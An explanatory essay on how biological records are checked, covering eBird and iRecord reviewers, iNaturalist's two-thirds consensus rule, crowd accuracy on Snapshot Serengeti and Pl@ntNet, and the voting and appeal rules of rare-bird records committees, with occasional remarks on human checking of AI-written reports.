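If the rare species is 1 in 100,000 instead, the same report with the same notes is only 16% likely to be right, so a description that would satisfy a reviewer for one bird can be far too little for another. If other people photographed a rare bird at the site yesterday, and there is a 50% chance that the observer is looking at that bird, a bare report is about 99% likely to be right. eBird tells observers that "Continuing" is sometimes enough documentation for such a bird. But people who have gone to see a rare bird may be quicker to mistake a common one for it, so 99% is probably too high.

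The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that the same mistake wouldn't have produced both. A second observer who identified the bird separately, with the same error rates, would raise the probability that a bare report is correct from 9% to 90%. If the second observer only went along with a confident friend who made the first report, it would stay at about 9%. Notes have the same weakness when an observer decides what the bird was, looks it up in a field guide and then "remembers" the features on the page. A photograph is better partly because the observer's hopes don't change what the camera records.

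In practice reviewers don't know these numbers. The rate of mistakes is the hardest to estimate, and it varies with the species and the conditions. DVOC's *Philly eBird Reviewers*, for example, notes that loons, gulls and hawks are tricky to identify, and more so at a distance or in bad weather. Baker, who led the survey of recording schemes, has since developed statistical models that use Bayes' rule to account for this kind of context. Most reviewers do something similar by judgement.

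### How much should the observer's reputation count?

A good reputation is evidence that someone rarely makes mistakes, which matters a great deal in the example above. The table changes only how often the observer mistakes the common bird for the rare one.

| How often the observer makes the mistake | Chance that a bare report is right | How many times likelier the extra evidence must be if the report is true, to reach 95% |
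|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 20 |
| 1% | 9% | 200 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,000 |

It can be reasonable for a reviewer to accept a short note from a careful birder but ask a stranger for a photograph. Massa quotes the Cornell Lab's reviewer handbook as saying that known eBirders "can reasonably be held to a lower standard" for minor rarities or birds already known to be present. The handbook's wording doesn't extend this to major rarities, for which even a 0.1% error rate could be too high. Massa adds that people sometimes argue about who gets the lower standard.

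British guidance relies on reputation too. Butterfly Conservation's *Validation and verification essentials* suggests asking whether the recorder has had similar records accepted, whether they have relevant training, and whether the verifier has seen them make identifications. It says many verifiers keep a list of trusted recorders whose records they can accept. It also calls for stricter checks on records that would change what is known about a species, and says the most surprising records may need a photograph or specimen.

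Newcomers are at a disadvantage. Harvey and colleagues describe "Plausible" as a category for records that look reasonable but come from someone who may lack the experience or resources to be sure. Two people could therefore report the same common moth on the same night with the same notes, and a verifier could mark the known recorder's record "Considered correct" and the newcomer's "Plausible". Only the first would go to the NBN database. The verifier cannot yet tell careful newcomers from careless ones, so other newcomers' mistakes count against a careful one. iRecord's *Guidance for verifiers* (2020) presents "Plausible" as kinder than outright rejection, which might put a beginner off.

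Verifiers on iRecord can see how many records of the species and its wider group a person has submitted, and how many of those records they or other verifiers have accepted. These counts don't reflect experience gained elsewhere, as the guidance points out, so a retired entomologist who joined last week would look like a beginner.

Relying on a recorder's reputation can also let mistakes through. iRecord's *Guidance for verifiers* (2017) describes a setting that marks a recorder as "trusted", either for everything or only for a particular region, survey or group of species. The verifier can then accept all of that person's records at once. The guidance urges caution because even experts make data-entry errors, and it says that one verifier may not know whom another has marked as trusted. The 2020 edition has no section on this setting. For records without photographs, it suggests sorting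 by recorder, ticking the whole page and unticking any that look doubtful, which is quick but makes acceptance the default.

If a verifier unknowingly accepts a trusted person's mistake, it counts as another accepted record and makes that person look more reliable. A newcomer whose correct records keep failing verification for lack of evidence looks less reliable. A high score may therefore partly reflect existing trust, as with eBird's expertise model.

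The 2017 guidance more usefully suggests judging a recorder's reliability by checking the accuracy of all their photographed records. If someone identifies 98 out of 100 photographed hoverflies correctly, the verifier has some reason to trust their records without photographs. The photographed hoverflies may be easier or harder to identify than the others, and a person may take more photographs when unsure, but this at least tests the recorder against evidence that somebody else can examine.

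An observer who is reliable at home is also not always reliable elsewhere. eBird warns that a note such as "Have seen this species many times in my backyard" can be a bad sign in a report of a rare bird. Travelling birdwatchers often misidentify birds because they assume that a species common at home is also common in the place they are visiting.

### How people become reviewers

eBird chooses reviewers for their knowledge of local birds or of eBird itself, and for their ability to explain things to other people. eBird requires applicants to take its free Essentials course, which covers good practice in using the site. Its help page doesn't mention an identification test, and it says that some volunteer jobs, such as those that don't involve judging records, may suit people who aren't expert birders.

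Many eBird reviewers don't apply for the role. Kelling says eBird staff contact people who already submit many records from a region that needs a reviewer. Where eBird has no active users, as in Kamchatka in Russia, staff search birding mailing lists for someone who posts good observations, but this works least often. Letting partner organisations recruit their own reviewers works best. Hosch got an email from the outgoing reviewer about a month after she finished high school. eBird has more than 2,000 reviewers, according to Burgin's *eBird Reviewer Spotlight*.

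This selection has the same weakness as judging a record by the observer's name, since it depends heavily on whom people already trust. It also does not separate skill at identifying birds from skill at writing tactful emails. Kelling found that eBird needed different people for the two jobs, and in 2018 planned to let identification experts concentrate on difficult records while good communicators helped users fill in their checklists properly.

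iRecord appoints verifiers in agreement with the national recording schemes. A large scheme may have one for each county, while a small one may have only a few experts for the whole country. Butterfly Conservation also encourages its county recorders, the volunteers who check butterfly and moth records for each county, to take on assistants who don't need much experience. An assistant might begin with permission to check only distinctive species with photographs, such as a Peacock butterfly, and take on harder species as their skills improve.

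This seems a sensible way to train someone, partly because the county recorder can check the assistant's answers against the same photographs. It doesn't give the assistant much practice with records that have no photograph, where they would have to judge the notes and the person who wrote them. No one can mark their answers on those records in the same way, because the county recorder doesn't know what the insect was either.

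## When can agreement among non-experts replace an expert?

When a record has a clear photograph, anyone can look at the evidence, so a platform can collect several opinions instead of waiting for one trusted reviewer. iNaturalist works this way. Anybody can identify other users' observations, and experts' identifications get no extra weight, as Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*. These identifications matter to scientists because iNaturalist sends only Research Grade observations to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that many researchers use.

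### How iNaturalist counts identifications

An observation needs a photograph or sound recording, a date, a location and a wild organism to reach Research Grade. It also needs at least two identifications, and more than two-thirds of them must agree, usually on the species. The observer's own identification counts, so agreement from one other person can be enough.

iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* sets out the calculation. The software scores every species that somebody has suggested, and every larger group that contains it:

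score = identifications in favour ÷ (identifications in favour + identifications against)

An identification of a species also counts in favour of its genus and family. The software then chooses the narrowest group with at least two identifications in its favour and a score above two-thirds.

iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?* follows a real photograph of a ladybird through this process. The observer calls it a Three-banded Ladybird, and another user says only that it belongs to the ladybird family. Nobody has contradicted the observer, so the page displays the species, although the two people agree only on the family. A third person then identifies it as a Seven-spotted Ladybird. Each species now has one identification for it and one against, a score of one half, so the displayed label moves back to the family. Two more people choose Seven-spotted. That makes three out of four,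 or 75%, and the observation becomes Research Grade as a Seven-spotted Ladybird. The family-level identification doesn't count for or against either species.

If only one of those last two people had turned up, the score would have been exactly two-thirds, which isn't enough. When someone reported this as a bug, iNaturalist staff member loarie (2019) replied in *2/3 identifiers agree, but observation not research grade* that the score has to be higher than two-thirds. Two people are therefore enough if nobody objects, but it takes three to outvote one dissenter and five to outvote two. iNaturalist tilts the rule slightly towards dissenters because it has found that they are often right. As a result, many observations get stuck. A forum user in *Blog Post Discussion*, a thread about a December 2025 survey of identifiers, points to a collection of more than half a million observations that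 need attention, many split two against one.

People can also dissent by being less specific. Suppose two users have named a species and a third identifies only the family. iNaturalist used to count the third user as disagreeing with the species, but now asks whether they do, according to its *Identification Disagreements Are Now Explicit*. If they do disagree, the species' score drops to two-thirds and the label moves back to a broader group. iNaturalist's *Clarifying Ancestor Disagreements* defends such votes as a way to stop people from naming a species when the evidence doesn't support one. Users can also vote that a label such as a genus is as good as it can be, and the observation can then become Research Grade at that level, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*.

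A new identification can remove an observation's Research Grade status years after it was granted, and iNaturalist includes the change in its weekly export. Observers can reject the group's label on their own observations, but since October 2025 an observation has been able to reach Research Grade only if its displayed label matches the group's.

### What Snapshot Serengeti found

Snapshot Serengeti is a website where volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) used it to test how accurate a group of untrained people can be. More than 28,000 volunteers took part, after a short tutorial but no test. They chose from 48 species and species groups, with filters such as horn shape to help beginners.

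The site showed each image to volunteers until ten had chosen the same species, enough had pressed a "nothing here" button, or the image had 25 identifications. In practice, images with animals got 26 identifications on average, because volunteers classified images faster than the cameras produced them. The species with the most votes became the image's label, even without a majority. The analysis left out the 6% of images in which volunteers typically reported more than one species.

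Experts then identified the animals in 3,829 randomly chosen images, which gave the researchers something to compare the volunteers with.

| Who identified the animal | Agreement with the experts' consensus |
|---|---|
| One volunteer | about 85% |
| One expert | 96.6% |
| All the volunteers combined | 97.9% |

Single experts did slightly worse than the combined volunteers, probably because people going through thousands of photographs get tired and sometimes click on the wrong animal. The gap is small, though, and the standard of comparison was called a "consensus" even though more than one expert independently identified the animal in only 135 of the images. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found an image difficult, so if the expert and the volunteers made the same mistake, it could have counted as correct. It seems safest to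 conclude that about 26 volunteers together were roughly as good as one expert.

The votes also showed which answers to doubt. Swanson and colleagues measured disagreement with a score called evenness, which is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when the votes are split equally:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln S

Here pᵢ is the share of votes for species i, and S is the number of species that received votes. If 14 people vote for wildebeest and one for buffalo, the score is 0.35. If seven vote for wildebeest, five for buffalo and three for topi, a kind of antelope, the score is 0.95. The combined answer was right for 99.8% of images that scored below 0.5, but for only 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75.

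An expert could therefore skip most images and concentrate on those on which volunteers disagree. Checking these would also catch some plausible mistakes that eBird's filters miss, because other volunteers may choose a different species.

The experts couldn't identify the animal in 29 of the images, or 0.8%, because too little of it was visible. The website still assigned each of these images a species, and the researchers counted all 29 as errors, more than a third of the 79 in the sample. On the remaining images, the volunteers were right almost 99% of the time.

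Snapshot Serengeti had no "I don't know" button because students who tested an early version had used it too much, and Swanson and colleagues advise other projects not to offer one. Volunteers apparently pressed "nothing here" instead when they were unsure. The share who did so on an image that contained an animal was the best predictor of whether experts would find the image impossible to identify. A project could require volunteers to choose and still mark such an image as unconfirmed.

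### Why several people can beat one

Suppose that three people each identify 85% of photographs correctly, that their mistakes are independent, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. All three are right 0.85³ = 61.4% of the time. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for each person alone.

With five such people the majority would be right 97% of the time, and with ten more than 99%. Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers did worse, reaching about 90% with five votes per image and 95% with ten, and levelling off near 98% after 20. The most likely reason is that their mistakes weren't independent, since many people misidentify a blurred jackal at the edge of a photograph in the same way.

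In *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms*, Silvertown, Harvey and colleagues (2015) studied iSpot, a website where users identify one another's photographs. Users mistook the Green-veined White butterfly for the Small White about ten times as often as the reverse. The researchers suspect that beginners didn't know the Green-veined White existed. If so, a second beginner would probably make the same mistake as the first.

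People can also copy each other. The next table covers two people who are each right 85% of the time and look at the same 4,000 photographs, again with only one possible wrong answer for each. In the last column, the second person copies the first 30% of the time and otherwise decides independently.

| | Independent | Some copying |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,890 | 3,043 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 243 |
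| They disagree | 1,020 | 714 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 3.0% | 7.4% |

Copying between non-experts more than doubles the error rate among the answers they agree on. It also produces more agreement, so a platform that measured progress by the number of records with a consensus would appear to be improving. Two independent people are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are several possible ones, but this doesn't help much when a species has one obvious lookalike.

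iNaturalist lists earlier identifications on the page, and in many cases users can support one by clicking a button marked "Agree?". iNaturalist has removed the button from some observations that were already Research Grade, to discourage people from adding identifications that nobody needs. But the second identification matters most, and the person who makes it can still see the first. In a post about its own accuracy tests, iNaturalist acknowledges "some group-think" among identifiers. An office that asks two people to check the same AI-written report could avoid this fairly easily by hiding the first person's verdict until the second has answered.

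### Should better identifiers get more votes?

iSpot gives more weight to users with a good record. Each user has a separate reputation score for each of eight groups, such as birds, plants and invertebrates. If Brian says that a butterfly is a Ringlet and Carol agrees, the software adds their invertebrate scores together. Once the total passes a threshold, Ringlet becomes the "Likely ID", unless another name has a higher total. Brian also gains up to one point, depending on Carol's score. Since nobody would have any reputation at the start, the site gave high scores to a small number of recognised experts.

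Silvertown and colleagues sent 46,736 of iSpot's plant and moth records to iRecord as an outside check. Experts there examined 3,287 of them and accepted 94% of the plants and 92% of the moths. That is encouraging, but we don't know whether the experts chose easy records. Silvertown and colleagues also report that, in a large sample of cases where users had proposed two names, the reputation system improved the accuracy of the name in 57%. This is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had no independent identifications for these cases and assumed that the winning name was right.

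The eight groups are very broad, so someone who earns a high invertebrate score by identifying beetles gets the same extra weight when they identify a starfish. The researchers argue that in practice specialists mostly stick to what they know. A user's score can't go down, however many mistakes they make.

Pl@ntNet, an app for identifying plants from photographs, uses a formula based on how many different species a user has identified correctly. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*. Nobody has a list of the right answers, so the software has to estimate the answers and the users' skill together:

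1. It gives every user the same weight and finds the species with the most weighted votes for each plant.
2. It counts the species that each user has identified in agreement with those results. A species that the user photographed counts as one, and a species that they identified only in other people's photographs counts as a tenth.
3. It turns the rounded count, n, into a new weight, and repeats the process until the results settle.

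The weight is w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74. The software accepts a label if the votes for it have a total weight of at least 2 and make up at least 70% of the weight of all votes on that plant.

| Species identified (n) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 8.23 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 |

Three newcomers who agree have enough combined weight to settle a label, but two don't. If a botanist who has identified 100 species disagrees with the three, the botanist's label wins with 79% of the total weight, whereas on iNaturalist the newcomers' label would win.

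A user credited with eight species can settle a label alone if nobody objects, which seems a low bar. As the formula is written, these unopposed labels count towards the user's species total, so the user's weight can keep growing without anyone else looking at their plants, and mistakes don't reduce it. Lefort and colleagues chose to count species instead of measuring how often users agree because an agreement score would make an expert who corrects common mistakes look unreliable.

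The researchers tested Pl@ntNet's method on 6.7 million observations from south-western Europe. For 26,811 of these, at least one of 98 botanical experts had identified the plant, and the researchers treated that identification as correct. Pl@ntNet's method matched the experts 99% of the time, a simple majority vote 97%, and a version of iNaturalist's two-thirds rule only 60%.

Most of the two-thirds rule's 60% error rate comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted an observation as an error if a method left it unlabeled. The rule needs at least two votes, and about 36% of the test observations had only one, so its accuracy could not exceed about 64%. The majority vote could not be wrong on those observations, because the only vote was the expert's. The two-thirds rule does withhold a lot of usable data, though, keeping only 23% of the full set.

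The 1,263 test observations on which users disagreed are more informative. Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species that the experts had identified in them, compared with 71% for the majority vote and 41% for the two-thirds rule. Because the data still included the experts' own votes, this shows that the formula gives experts enough weight to outvote other users, but not how well those users would have done without them.

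iNaturalist has considered using track records too. In an early experiment with about 3,000 expert identifications, iNaturalist counted a "win" when someone was the first to suggest a name that others later adopted, and a "fail" when the group rejected their suggestion. Its model estimated that an observation was 99% likely to be right if its identifiers had 200 wins and no fails for that group of species, but only 62% likely with 10 wins and 10 fails. iNaturalist worried that a weighted system might turn identification into a game, or that users wouldn't understand why one observation had reached Research Grade and another hadn't. One user pointed out that a person with many fails might be an expert who keeps correcting a mistake that everyone else makes.

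Astronomers can get around that problem by measuring how accurate each volunteer is. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) describes a search for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light from objects behind them. About one in ten of the images that volunteers saw had a known answer. The software used these to estimate how often each volunteer recognised a lens, and how often they recognised that an image had none. It then used Bayes' rule to combine their votes on the other images. If a volunteer spots 90% of lenses and mistakes 5% of other images for lenses, their "yes" multiplies the odds of a lens by 18. A "yes" from someone who says it half the time whatever the image shows leaves the odds unchanged.

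Known answers take work to prepare, and not every project uses them. *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026) asked volunteers to classify galaxies by shape, and gave more weight to those who agreed with the majority more often and those who had classified more galaxies. That should reduce the influence of careless volunteers, but it also penalises anyone who is right when most are wrong.

### When the crowd gets it wrong

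On Snapshot Serengeti, the volunteers' combined answer was always right when it was giraffe or hippopotamus, but only 70% of the time when it was jackal and 50% when it was aardwolf, an animal that looks like a small striped hyena. Volunteers were generally more likely both to miss rare species and to report them wrongly. They get little practice with these species and, as other studies have found, are keen to report them. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even with 30 votes per image. Swanson and colleagues suggest that anyone studying a rare species should have an expert check the contested images of it and of similar-looking animals.

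More votes can even make the result worse. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right and there is one tempting wrong answer, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three people and only 25% with 11. Santos-Fernandez, Vercelloni and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *Increasing trust in new data sources*. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to classify corals and other life in photographs of the Great Barrier Reef. On difficult images, beginners can outvote the few people who know the answer. The researchers used images with known answers to estimate each person's ability, allowing for how hard the images were. For difficult tasks, they got better results when they counted only the votes of the more able groups and weighted them by ability.

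Weighting votes can't help if nobody competent has voted. On iSpot's South African site, users identified 97% of mammals to species but only 45% of insects, and gave the rest a broader name such as a genus or family. Giving a broader name is reasonable when people don't know the species. Agreeing on a species anyway is more worrying, and may partly explain why only about 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct in a test described in *A larger experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations* (loarie, 2024).

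A group checking AI outputs could have the same problem. If five people read an AI-written summary and none of them opens the sources, their agreement shows only that the summary sounds right to them. A sixth reader wouldn't add much unless they checked the sources or knew the subject.

Suppose two iNaturalist users have agreed on the wrong name for a beetle and an expert disagrees. The expert's vote removes the wrong species name, because the score falls to two-thirds. But if the first two users don't change their minds, it takes five people to establish the right name, and the site may not have five people who can recognise the beetle.

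## When does a case go to a committee, and how does it decide?

Reports of the rarest birds go to a separate records committee, a panel of experts who vote on whether the evidence is good enough for the official records of a county, state or country. These committees are much older than eBird. Britain's national committee dates from 1959, and before then local organisations judged rare birds by varying standards.

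A record normally goes to a committee because of the species, whether or not anyone doubts the sighting. Each committee publishes a list of species and asks for evidence whenever someone reports one of them. The California Bird Records Committee's list generally covers species found in the state or its waters no more than 50 times, or no more than twice a year on average over the past ten years (*Bylaws*, last revised January 2026). The Emperor Goose is still on the list despite 105 accepted records because it averages only one a year (Benson, Birch and Brady 2026, *The 50th Annual Report of the California Bird Records Committee*). Members can also vote to add species that are hard to identify, and they consider any species that would be new to the state.

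The cut-off depends partly on how much work the members can take on. *Digest of the Minutes of the Annual Meetings* (Binford, Bailey and Heindel) lists several changes to California's cut-off, which was 20 records in total in 1973, four a year in 1975, and two a year with a maximum of 20 in 1981. In 1987 the members discussed adding birds that are rare only in one part of the state or at one season, but felt they already had enough to do. The Missouri Bird Records Committee (2018) does consider such birds, as well as remarkably high counts, so its criteria are closer to those of an eBird filter.

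Britain's national list also combines rarity with difficulty of identification, according to *Enhancing Data Quality of Bird Records for the National Biodiversity Network* (Moran and Musgrove, 2011). For use in Record Cleaner, Moran and Musgrove rated British birds from 1, for species that most birdwatchers can identify easily, such as the Oystercatcher, to 4, for species that are seriously challenging to identify. They gave a 4 to most rare species that resemble a more common one, and they call the ratings entirely subjective.

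A published list is simple, and it doesn't rely on anyone noticing that a report looks odd. Someone overseeing AI could do the same by sending every AI-written drug dosage to a panel, however routine it seemed. But a committee can only judge what people send in. *Documenting Rarities*, a guide for Pennsylvania birders, describes a Reddish Egret that as many as 50 people saw at Presque Isle in 1953. None submitted notes, so the species didn't make it onto the state list.

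### Britain's three levels

County committees in Britain deal with birds that are rare locally, which the British Trust for Ornithology's *Rare & scarce birds* describes as typically species that turn up less than once a year in the area. The finder writes the description, and people who go to see the bird afterwards usually don't have to.

If the species is on the national list, the report goes to the British Birds Rarities Committee, preferably through the county recorder. The committee covers around 280 species and judges 1,200 to 1,500 reports a year. (Wales also has a panel for birds that are rare there but not in Britain as a whole.) The observer has to name the species, because the committee doesn't identify birds for people. Under the guidelines in the committee's *Submit a sighting*, an observer reporting a bird identified mainly by its calls should have seen it well enough to tell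 its family, describe at least three calls in full, and have previous experience of the species.

A species new to Britain must also pass the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU) committee that keeps the official British List. According to the BOU's *What is the BOURC and what does it do?*, the committee checks the identification again, then considers whether the bird reached Britain naturally or escaped from captivity. A file needs at least seven votes. The committee left the Paddyfield Pipit off the list because museum specimens and published research gave no evidence that the species migrates long distances. It judges historical records by separate criteria, partly because some collectors committed fraud, as in the Hastings Rarities affair.

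The BOU's committee very rarely disagrees with the national committee about an identification. This could mean that the national committee is very accurate, but the two groups also look at the same evidence and often share members. The national committee's chair always sits on both but doesn't vote in the national committee's normal assessments.

### How many votes does a record need?

The table compares the California and Missouri rules with those of a county bird club and the Malaysian committee.

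| Committee | Accepts | Refuses | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, nine voters | At most one vote against the identification | Five or more votes against | Votes again |
| Missouri, seven voters | 7–0 or 6–1 | 2–5 or worse | Votes again |
| County club, five voters | 5–0, and normally 4–1 | 0–5, and normally 1–4 | Discusses the record and votes again |
| Malaysia | At least 80% "accept" votes and no "reject" votes | Two or more "reject" votes | Keeps the record in view, normally until new evidence appears |

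In California, Missouri and the county club, the other members can outvote a single doubter, but two doubters are enough to prevent acceptance. Malaysia's committee is stricter, and one "reject" vote prevents acceptance. Its rules don't cover what happens to a record with 90% "accept" votes and one "reject", though presumably the members continue to consider it.

Invented numbers make it easier to see why committees do this. Suppose each of California's nine members votes independently and accepts 90% of genuine records and 30% of mistaken ones.

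| Result of the first vote | Genuine records | Mistaken records |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 77% | 0.04% |
| Voted on again | 22% | 10% |
| Refused | 0.1% | 90% |

With a simple majority, the committee would accept 99.9% of the genuine records but also 10% of the mistaken ones. The stricter rule prevents nearly all those false acceptances, but almost a quarter of genuine records don't get through on the first vote, so the option to vote again is very important. In practice the protection is weaker than this, because the members' mistakes won't be fully independent.

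Committees try to keep the first vote independent. Missouri's members can't discuss a record with each other until both have voted. California's members shouldn't lobby each other but may consult anyone outside the committee. In the county club, members see each other's decisions only after voting. This avoids the copying that can happen on iNaturalist.

If members of the California Bird Records Committee disagree, the secretary sends the record round again with everyone's votes and comments, and members may then discuss it. After three inconclusive rounds, they discuss it at a meeting and hold a final vote, where two votes against the identification are enough to refuse the record. Missouri and the county club also refuse records that still lack enough support at the end of the process.

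Discussion can improve a decision, since one member may notice something in a photograph that the others missed, but it can also give one person too much influence. Britain's national committee rejected a record of a storm petrel photographed south-west of Britain in 1988 because it couldn't rule out similar species. Martin Garner and Killian Mullarney later argued that the bird was probably a Swinhoe's Storm Petrel and that one expert's views had swayed the committee too much.

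Members can sometimes accept a less specific identification than the observer's. Most of the California committee thought that several features of a goose at Arcata in 2024 favoured a Taiga Bean-Goose. But other features fitted the very similar Tundra Bean-Goose better, and some Japanese and European experts thought it was a Tundra. Benson and colleagues report that the committee refused the record as a Taiga and then accepted it as "Taiga/Tundra". iNaturalist does something similar when its users can't agree on a species.

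### Who sits on a committee, and who sees the votes?

Members usually serve for a fixed term. California's members serve three years, and three of the nine seats are up for election each year. Missouri's serve seven years, with one seat up for election each year. Members of the British national committee normally retire after ten years. Staggered terms bring in new people while keeping some who remember earlier cases.

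California's voting members nominate and elect new members themselves, so they may choose people they already trust, which is also a risk in how eBird recruits reviewers. Outsiders have more say in Britain. Anyone can nominate a candidate for the national committee, and in a contested election each county can cast up to five votes and each bird observatory two. The committee has no vote, but it often puts forward a candidate, and there is an election only if somebody else stands.

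California's committee keeps the evidence, votes and comments permanently, and anyone can ask to see the evidence and comments on a decided record. Missouri's secretary gives outsiders a summary of the comments but not the members' evaluations. Northern Ireland's committee, NIRBC, keeps its votes on file but strictly confidential. Confidentiality may make it easier for a member to vote against a friend's record, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether members treat observers consistently.

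### What do acceptance rates tell us?

Committees publish how many reports they accept. The figures below come from Benson and colleagues; Carpenter and Leopold's *Texas Bird Records Committee Report for 2024*; Birds New Zealand's *2024 RAC Report* (2025); and the Washington Bird Records Committee's *WBRC Fall 2024 Meeting Results* (2024).

| Committee | Reports decided | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
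|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2024 | 171 | 159 | 93% |
| California, latest annual report | 208 | 178 | 86% |
| New Zealand, 2024 | 113 | 85 | 75% |
| Washington State, one meeting in November 2024 | 55 | 36 | 65% |

Britain's national committee has accepted about 85% of reports for many years. At county level, the Surrey Bird Club accepted more than 75% of nearly 100 reports at a meeting in June 2024.

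None of these rates measures accuracy. If ten of the 178 records that California accepted were mistakes, and ten of the 30 it refused were genuine, its acceptance rate would still be 86%. We also can't conclude that Texas birders are better than Washington's. The Washington committee may be stricter, its list may contain species that are harder to identify, or Texans may be less likely to submit weak reports.

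A refusal, like an unconfirmed record in eBird, is often weak evidence of whether the observer was right. The California committee refused 30 records, 27 of them because it did not consider the identification established and two because it doubted that the bird had arrived naturally. Members had no trouble identifying one of those two, a Red-tailed Tropicbird on a container ship from China.

Committees' reports rarely give separate acceptance rates for records with and without photographs, so it is hard to tell how much a photograph helps. A birder on the blog Peregrine Prints (2015) calculated that committees had accepted 86% of the birder's own photographed records and, at least in part, half of the others. The lists in the same post give different figures, six out of eight and three out of five, and 13 entries from one person are too few to show much. A photograph isn't always necessary,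 since one of the five Short-tailed Albatrosses in California's latest report was accepted on a written description alone.

### How do committees reopen old decisions?

Some committees reopen a case only when there is new evidence. Missouri's committee applies this rule to both accepted and refused records. The committee that keeps the British List also reviews, every five years, the species it has left off because it can't tell whether the birds were wild. New evidence can include a later pattern of sightings that makes natural arrival more plausible. Ross's Goose and the Falcated Duck have joined the list after such reviews.

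California's rules make it easier to reopen an accepted record than a refused one. Any member can ask to reopen an accepted record, and a simple majority is enough to do so. Reopening a refused record requires "new and substantial" evidence. Once a case is reopened, the rules favour the original decision. For example, a vote of five to four in favour of the identification leaves that decision in place, whether it was to accept or refuse the record.

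Better knowledge of how to identify a species can lead a committee to reverse its decision. In January 2014, somebody photographed a sea duck on Monterey Bay, and the California committee refused to accept it as a Stejneger's Scoter, an Asian species. The committee has now accepted the bird as the state's first, partly because birders understand the species' features better and partly because European experts gave their opinions. It could reach the new decision only because it had kept the photographs, which are slightly soft but show the bill and flanks well enough.

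A change in classification can also send an old record back to a committee. The British Ornithologists' Union's *Changes to the British List (12 Feb 2024)* includes the acceptance of a Taiga Flycatcher from 1976, when ornithologists still treated the species as a form of the Red-breasted Flycatcher.

Other reviews remove records. In 1983 Britain's national committee began to re-examine its accepted records of the Greenish Warbler. The members suspected that some of the drab grey birds from late autumn and winter were Siberian Chiffchaffs, a form of a common species. They examined 48 records from 1958 to 1970 and rejected 20, or 42%.

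The 42% is worrying, but it can't be applied to all accepted rarities, because the committee had picked a species it already had reason to doubt. Some of the 20 may also have been genuine Greenish Warblers whose old descriptions didn't rule out a Chiffchaff.

Two committees can both accept a record that is later rejected. In May 1998 birdwatchers found a curlew at Druridge Bay in Northumberland, and most observers thought it was a Slender-billed Curlew, one of the rarest birds in the world. The national committee and the committee that keeps the British List both accepted the identification, despite scepticism from some experts. It was rejected in 2013.

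### What if eBird and a committee disagree?

A committee's decision can take months, so eBird encourages its reviewers to make preliminary judgements about records of rare species in the meantime. It recommends that reviewers follow the committee's decision when it comes, but doesn't require it.

A record can therefore stay on eBird's public map after a state committee has rejected it, or stay off the map after the committee has accepted it. A scientist counting rare birds could get different totals from the two sources. It is unclear how often this happens. California's committee members have less freedom than eBird's reviewers, because in anything they publish they must either follow the committee's decisions or say where they have departed from them.

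Having a reviewer decide quickly and a committee decide later seems sensible. If a reviewer accepts a rare bird within a day or two, other birders can find it and take photographs, which gives the committee better evidence. The reviewer's decision is also often the only one, because committees don't consider most of the records that eBird flags. But reviewers need to update their decisions after the committee votes, or the preliminary judgement in effect becomes permanent.

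The committees also use eBird. When California's members considered whether a Yellow-headed Caracara, a South American bird of prey, could have reached Los Angeles without human help, they looked at recent sightings elsewhere. These included sightings in Mexico and the Dominican Republic, for which Benson and colleagues cite eBird checklists. Most members still doubted that the bird had arrived naturally. A mistaken eBird record could affect such a judgement, although a committee can check whether the checklist has a photograph.

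### What do people complain about?

The most obvious complaint is that committees are slow. Birds New Zealand typically replies to reports three to five months after receiving them. The Carolina Bird Club's *Recent and current reports to the South Carolina Bird Records Committee* lists birds from May 2026 in its October ballot. Some cases take much longer. Britain's first Northern Harrier appeared in 1982, and the national committee accepted it in 2007. Members cause some of the delay. Binford and colleagues mention a 1991 discussion about members in California who had kept numerous batches of records for months. The other members weren't ready to force anyone out and decided to apply pressure instead.

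The California Bird Records Committee now has a faster route for well-documented records of species that are fairly easy to identify and already have at least 20 accepted records. Members get a batch by email and have two weeks to object. A single objection sends a record back to the normal process; otherwise, the committee accepts it. This should save a lot of time, but it counts silence as a vote to accept. The secretary has to confirm that members received the batch, but not that they looked at it.

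Long forms also discourage people from reporting. eBird's *WSO Unveils New Rare-Bird Review Policy* explains that many Wisconsin birders had stopped writing full reports, so the state's committee changed its process in March 2018 to make reporting easier and decisions quicker.

Another complaint is that committees are too hard on people who see a rare bird alone. Alan Vittery, a British birdwatcher, said the national committee had told him it wouldn't consider his solo sightings without a photograph. The committee's current guidance says a photograph isn't necessary. Pennsylvania's committee puts records with independent reports from several observers in a higher class than records with only one report. California's bylaws allow committee members to look more closely at records from single or "untrustworthy" observers.

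Moran and Musgrove explain some of the suspicion. They write that British county committees tend to favour observers with a good track record over those who have a history of seeing rare birds alone and submitting "field guide perfect" descriptions, which read as if copied from a book. This is reasonable up to a point, but it is hard on careful observers who live where there are few other birders. The county club in the table has a good rule for such cases, which is that experience counts but the description should also convince someone who doesn't know the observer.

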